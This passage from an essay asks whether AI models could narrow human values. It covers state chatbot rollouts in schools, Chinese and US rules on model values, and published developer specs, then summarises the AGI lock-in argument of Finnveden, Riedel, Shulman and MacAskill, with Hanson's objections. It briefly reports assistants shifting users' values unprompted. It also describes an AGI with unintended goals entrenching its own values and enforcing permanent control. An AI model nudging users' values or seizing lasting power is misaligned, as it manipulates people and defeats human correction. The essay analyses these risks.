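A state can remove some of these protections by bringing an AI model into its schools, where pupils attend by law and teachers reward the right answer. In December 2025 El Salvador's government and xAI announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X after xAI changed its instructions. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with ChatGPT as its first model and a target of 20,000 upper secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers. It planned to add vocational schools and tens of thousands more pupils in 2026. These figures are targets from launch announcements and don't measure how much pupils use the models or what they use them for.

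Governments also make rules about the values that models express. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test for this. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

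In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company may find it cheaper to train one model for both the government and the public. Rules like these tend to make models within a country more alike, and could make models differ more between countries.

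Developers publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users toward an agenda and to present the strongest case for several sides of a contested question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them toward its own views, and it asks for reticence on divisive political issues. Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what its model does, which listeners to Reith's BBC could do only roughly. But a model that is reticent about elections can still favour growth over kindness in advice about a friendship, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment ordinary assistants shifted people's values without being instructed to.

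### Would the old causes of decline still act?

New media weakened several of the older sources. Printing gave Luther's readers an alternative to their bishop, and a satellite channel brought Swedes advertising and imported series before their government allowed it. Starting a rival AI company is very expensive, but some developers publish their models for anyone to run and modify, which gives dissenters something closer to their own printing press. These models will bring variety only if someone trains them to express different values.

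Users can leave an AI model, as Venezuelan audiences did when Chávez interrupted the news. Switching to another model takes a minute, and many people have never used any. About three quarters of the American non-users whom Pew surveyed in 2026 gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason. Leaving is harder when a school or an employer has chosen the model.

The Qing court ended Zhu Xi's dominance by withdrawing the reward for learning his doctrine. People consult AI models because they find them useful, so a government could not end the models' influence that way. But a government could cancel a contract to supply them to schools, and courts and parliaments could break up a dominant AI company, as they ended broadcasting monopolies. Military defeat or revolution could also remove a government that controlled its country's AI.

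Generational change may do less to limit one source's influence on values than it used to. Teachers die, and their successors teach somewhat differently, but a company can keep an old model running for as long as it likes. At present, though, companies replace their models every year or two.

### The argument that AI could make lock-in possible

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. MacAskill takes up their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has the power to enforce rules, not today's chatbots. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do.

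Finnveden and his co-authors define global value lock-in as a change that greatly narrows the set of values powerful actors are likely to end up with. On this definition, a society could be locked in even if its citizens varied, as long as the people or machines in charge never changed. It could also remain open even if its citizens were like-minded.

The argument starts from the claim that values have changed mainly because people could not control the future. Rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and their institutions drifted from their founders' aims. Inventions and foreign rivals disrupted what remained. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argues more simply that technological, economic and demographic change causes much of the change in values, so values will change much more slowly once those slow down. This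 explanation fits the Reformation better than it fits Wang Yangming, who broke with Zhu Xi's teachings after studying bamboo and learning nothing from it. If people also change their values by thinking, they could keep doing so in a slower economy.

Next, someone must be able to give an AGI a lasting goal. In MacAskill's example, a world government writes a constitution and builds an AGI that understands it and wants to enforce it. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and many of the people most worried about AI expect the attempt to fail. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that researchers would solve the problem with enough time and effort. If the attempt failed, the constitution's values might not last, but an AGI with unintended goals might make its own values permanent instead.

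The goal must also survive. The government would store copies of the original AGI in several places and occasionally reload it to check whether its successors had drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had already objected that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change, and software "rots" as everything around it changes. An exact stored copy answers part of this objection, because people can consult the original instead of relying on memory or tradition. The harder problem, which Assmann saw in closed canons, is new questions. Madison's ghost would have to rule on issues Madison never imagined, and even a perfectly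 preserved mind could give new answers to them.

The AGI must also have power that nobody can challenge. MacAskill imagines AI police and armies loyal to the constitution, which would rule out the kind of defection that ends many dictatorships. He adds that a government able to design the minds of its future citizens would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support it. Hanson replies that competing immortals are easy to imagine, since bacteria compete and until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal. He thinks a takeover requires one AI to get far ahead of all others, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill thinks fast AI progress would likely turn one country's small lead into a decisive advantage. He also argues that lock-in does not require a single winner, since rivals could sign treaties that AGIs enforce, or settle into a stable balance if defence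 became much easier than attack.

Outside shocks must also stop. MacAskill expects invention to slow once people have discovered nearly everything useful, and he expects AI to foresee most of the disasters that have upset past governments. This part of the argument has the least evidence, because no society has ever run out of things to discover.

Finally, someone must want to lock in their values and succeed in doing so. The actions of past rulers give plenty of reason to expect attempts, and MacAskill cites religious persecutions and Stalin's purges. He argues that a government could make itself permanent in stages. If it can secure itself for 10 years, it can use those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

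Whether that works depends on how the risk changes from step to step. Suppose each step fails 10 percent of the time. After ten steps, which would take 10,230 years, the chance that the government has survived is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. If the chance of failure instead halves at every step, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if each period in power makes the next one much safer. Most of the governments described so far did not manage that, but they lacked the tools he has in mind.

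MacAskill thinks this is likely enough to prepare for, though he isn't confident that any of it will happen. In his book he accepts that preventing a bad lock-in may require locking in some institutions first, such as international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson considers this the more immediate danger, because a central authority strong enough to restrain competition between values could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.
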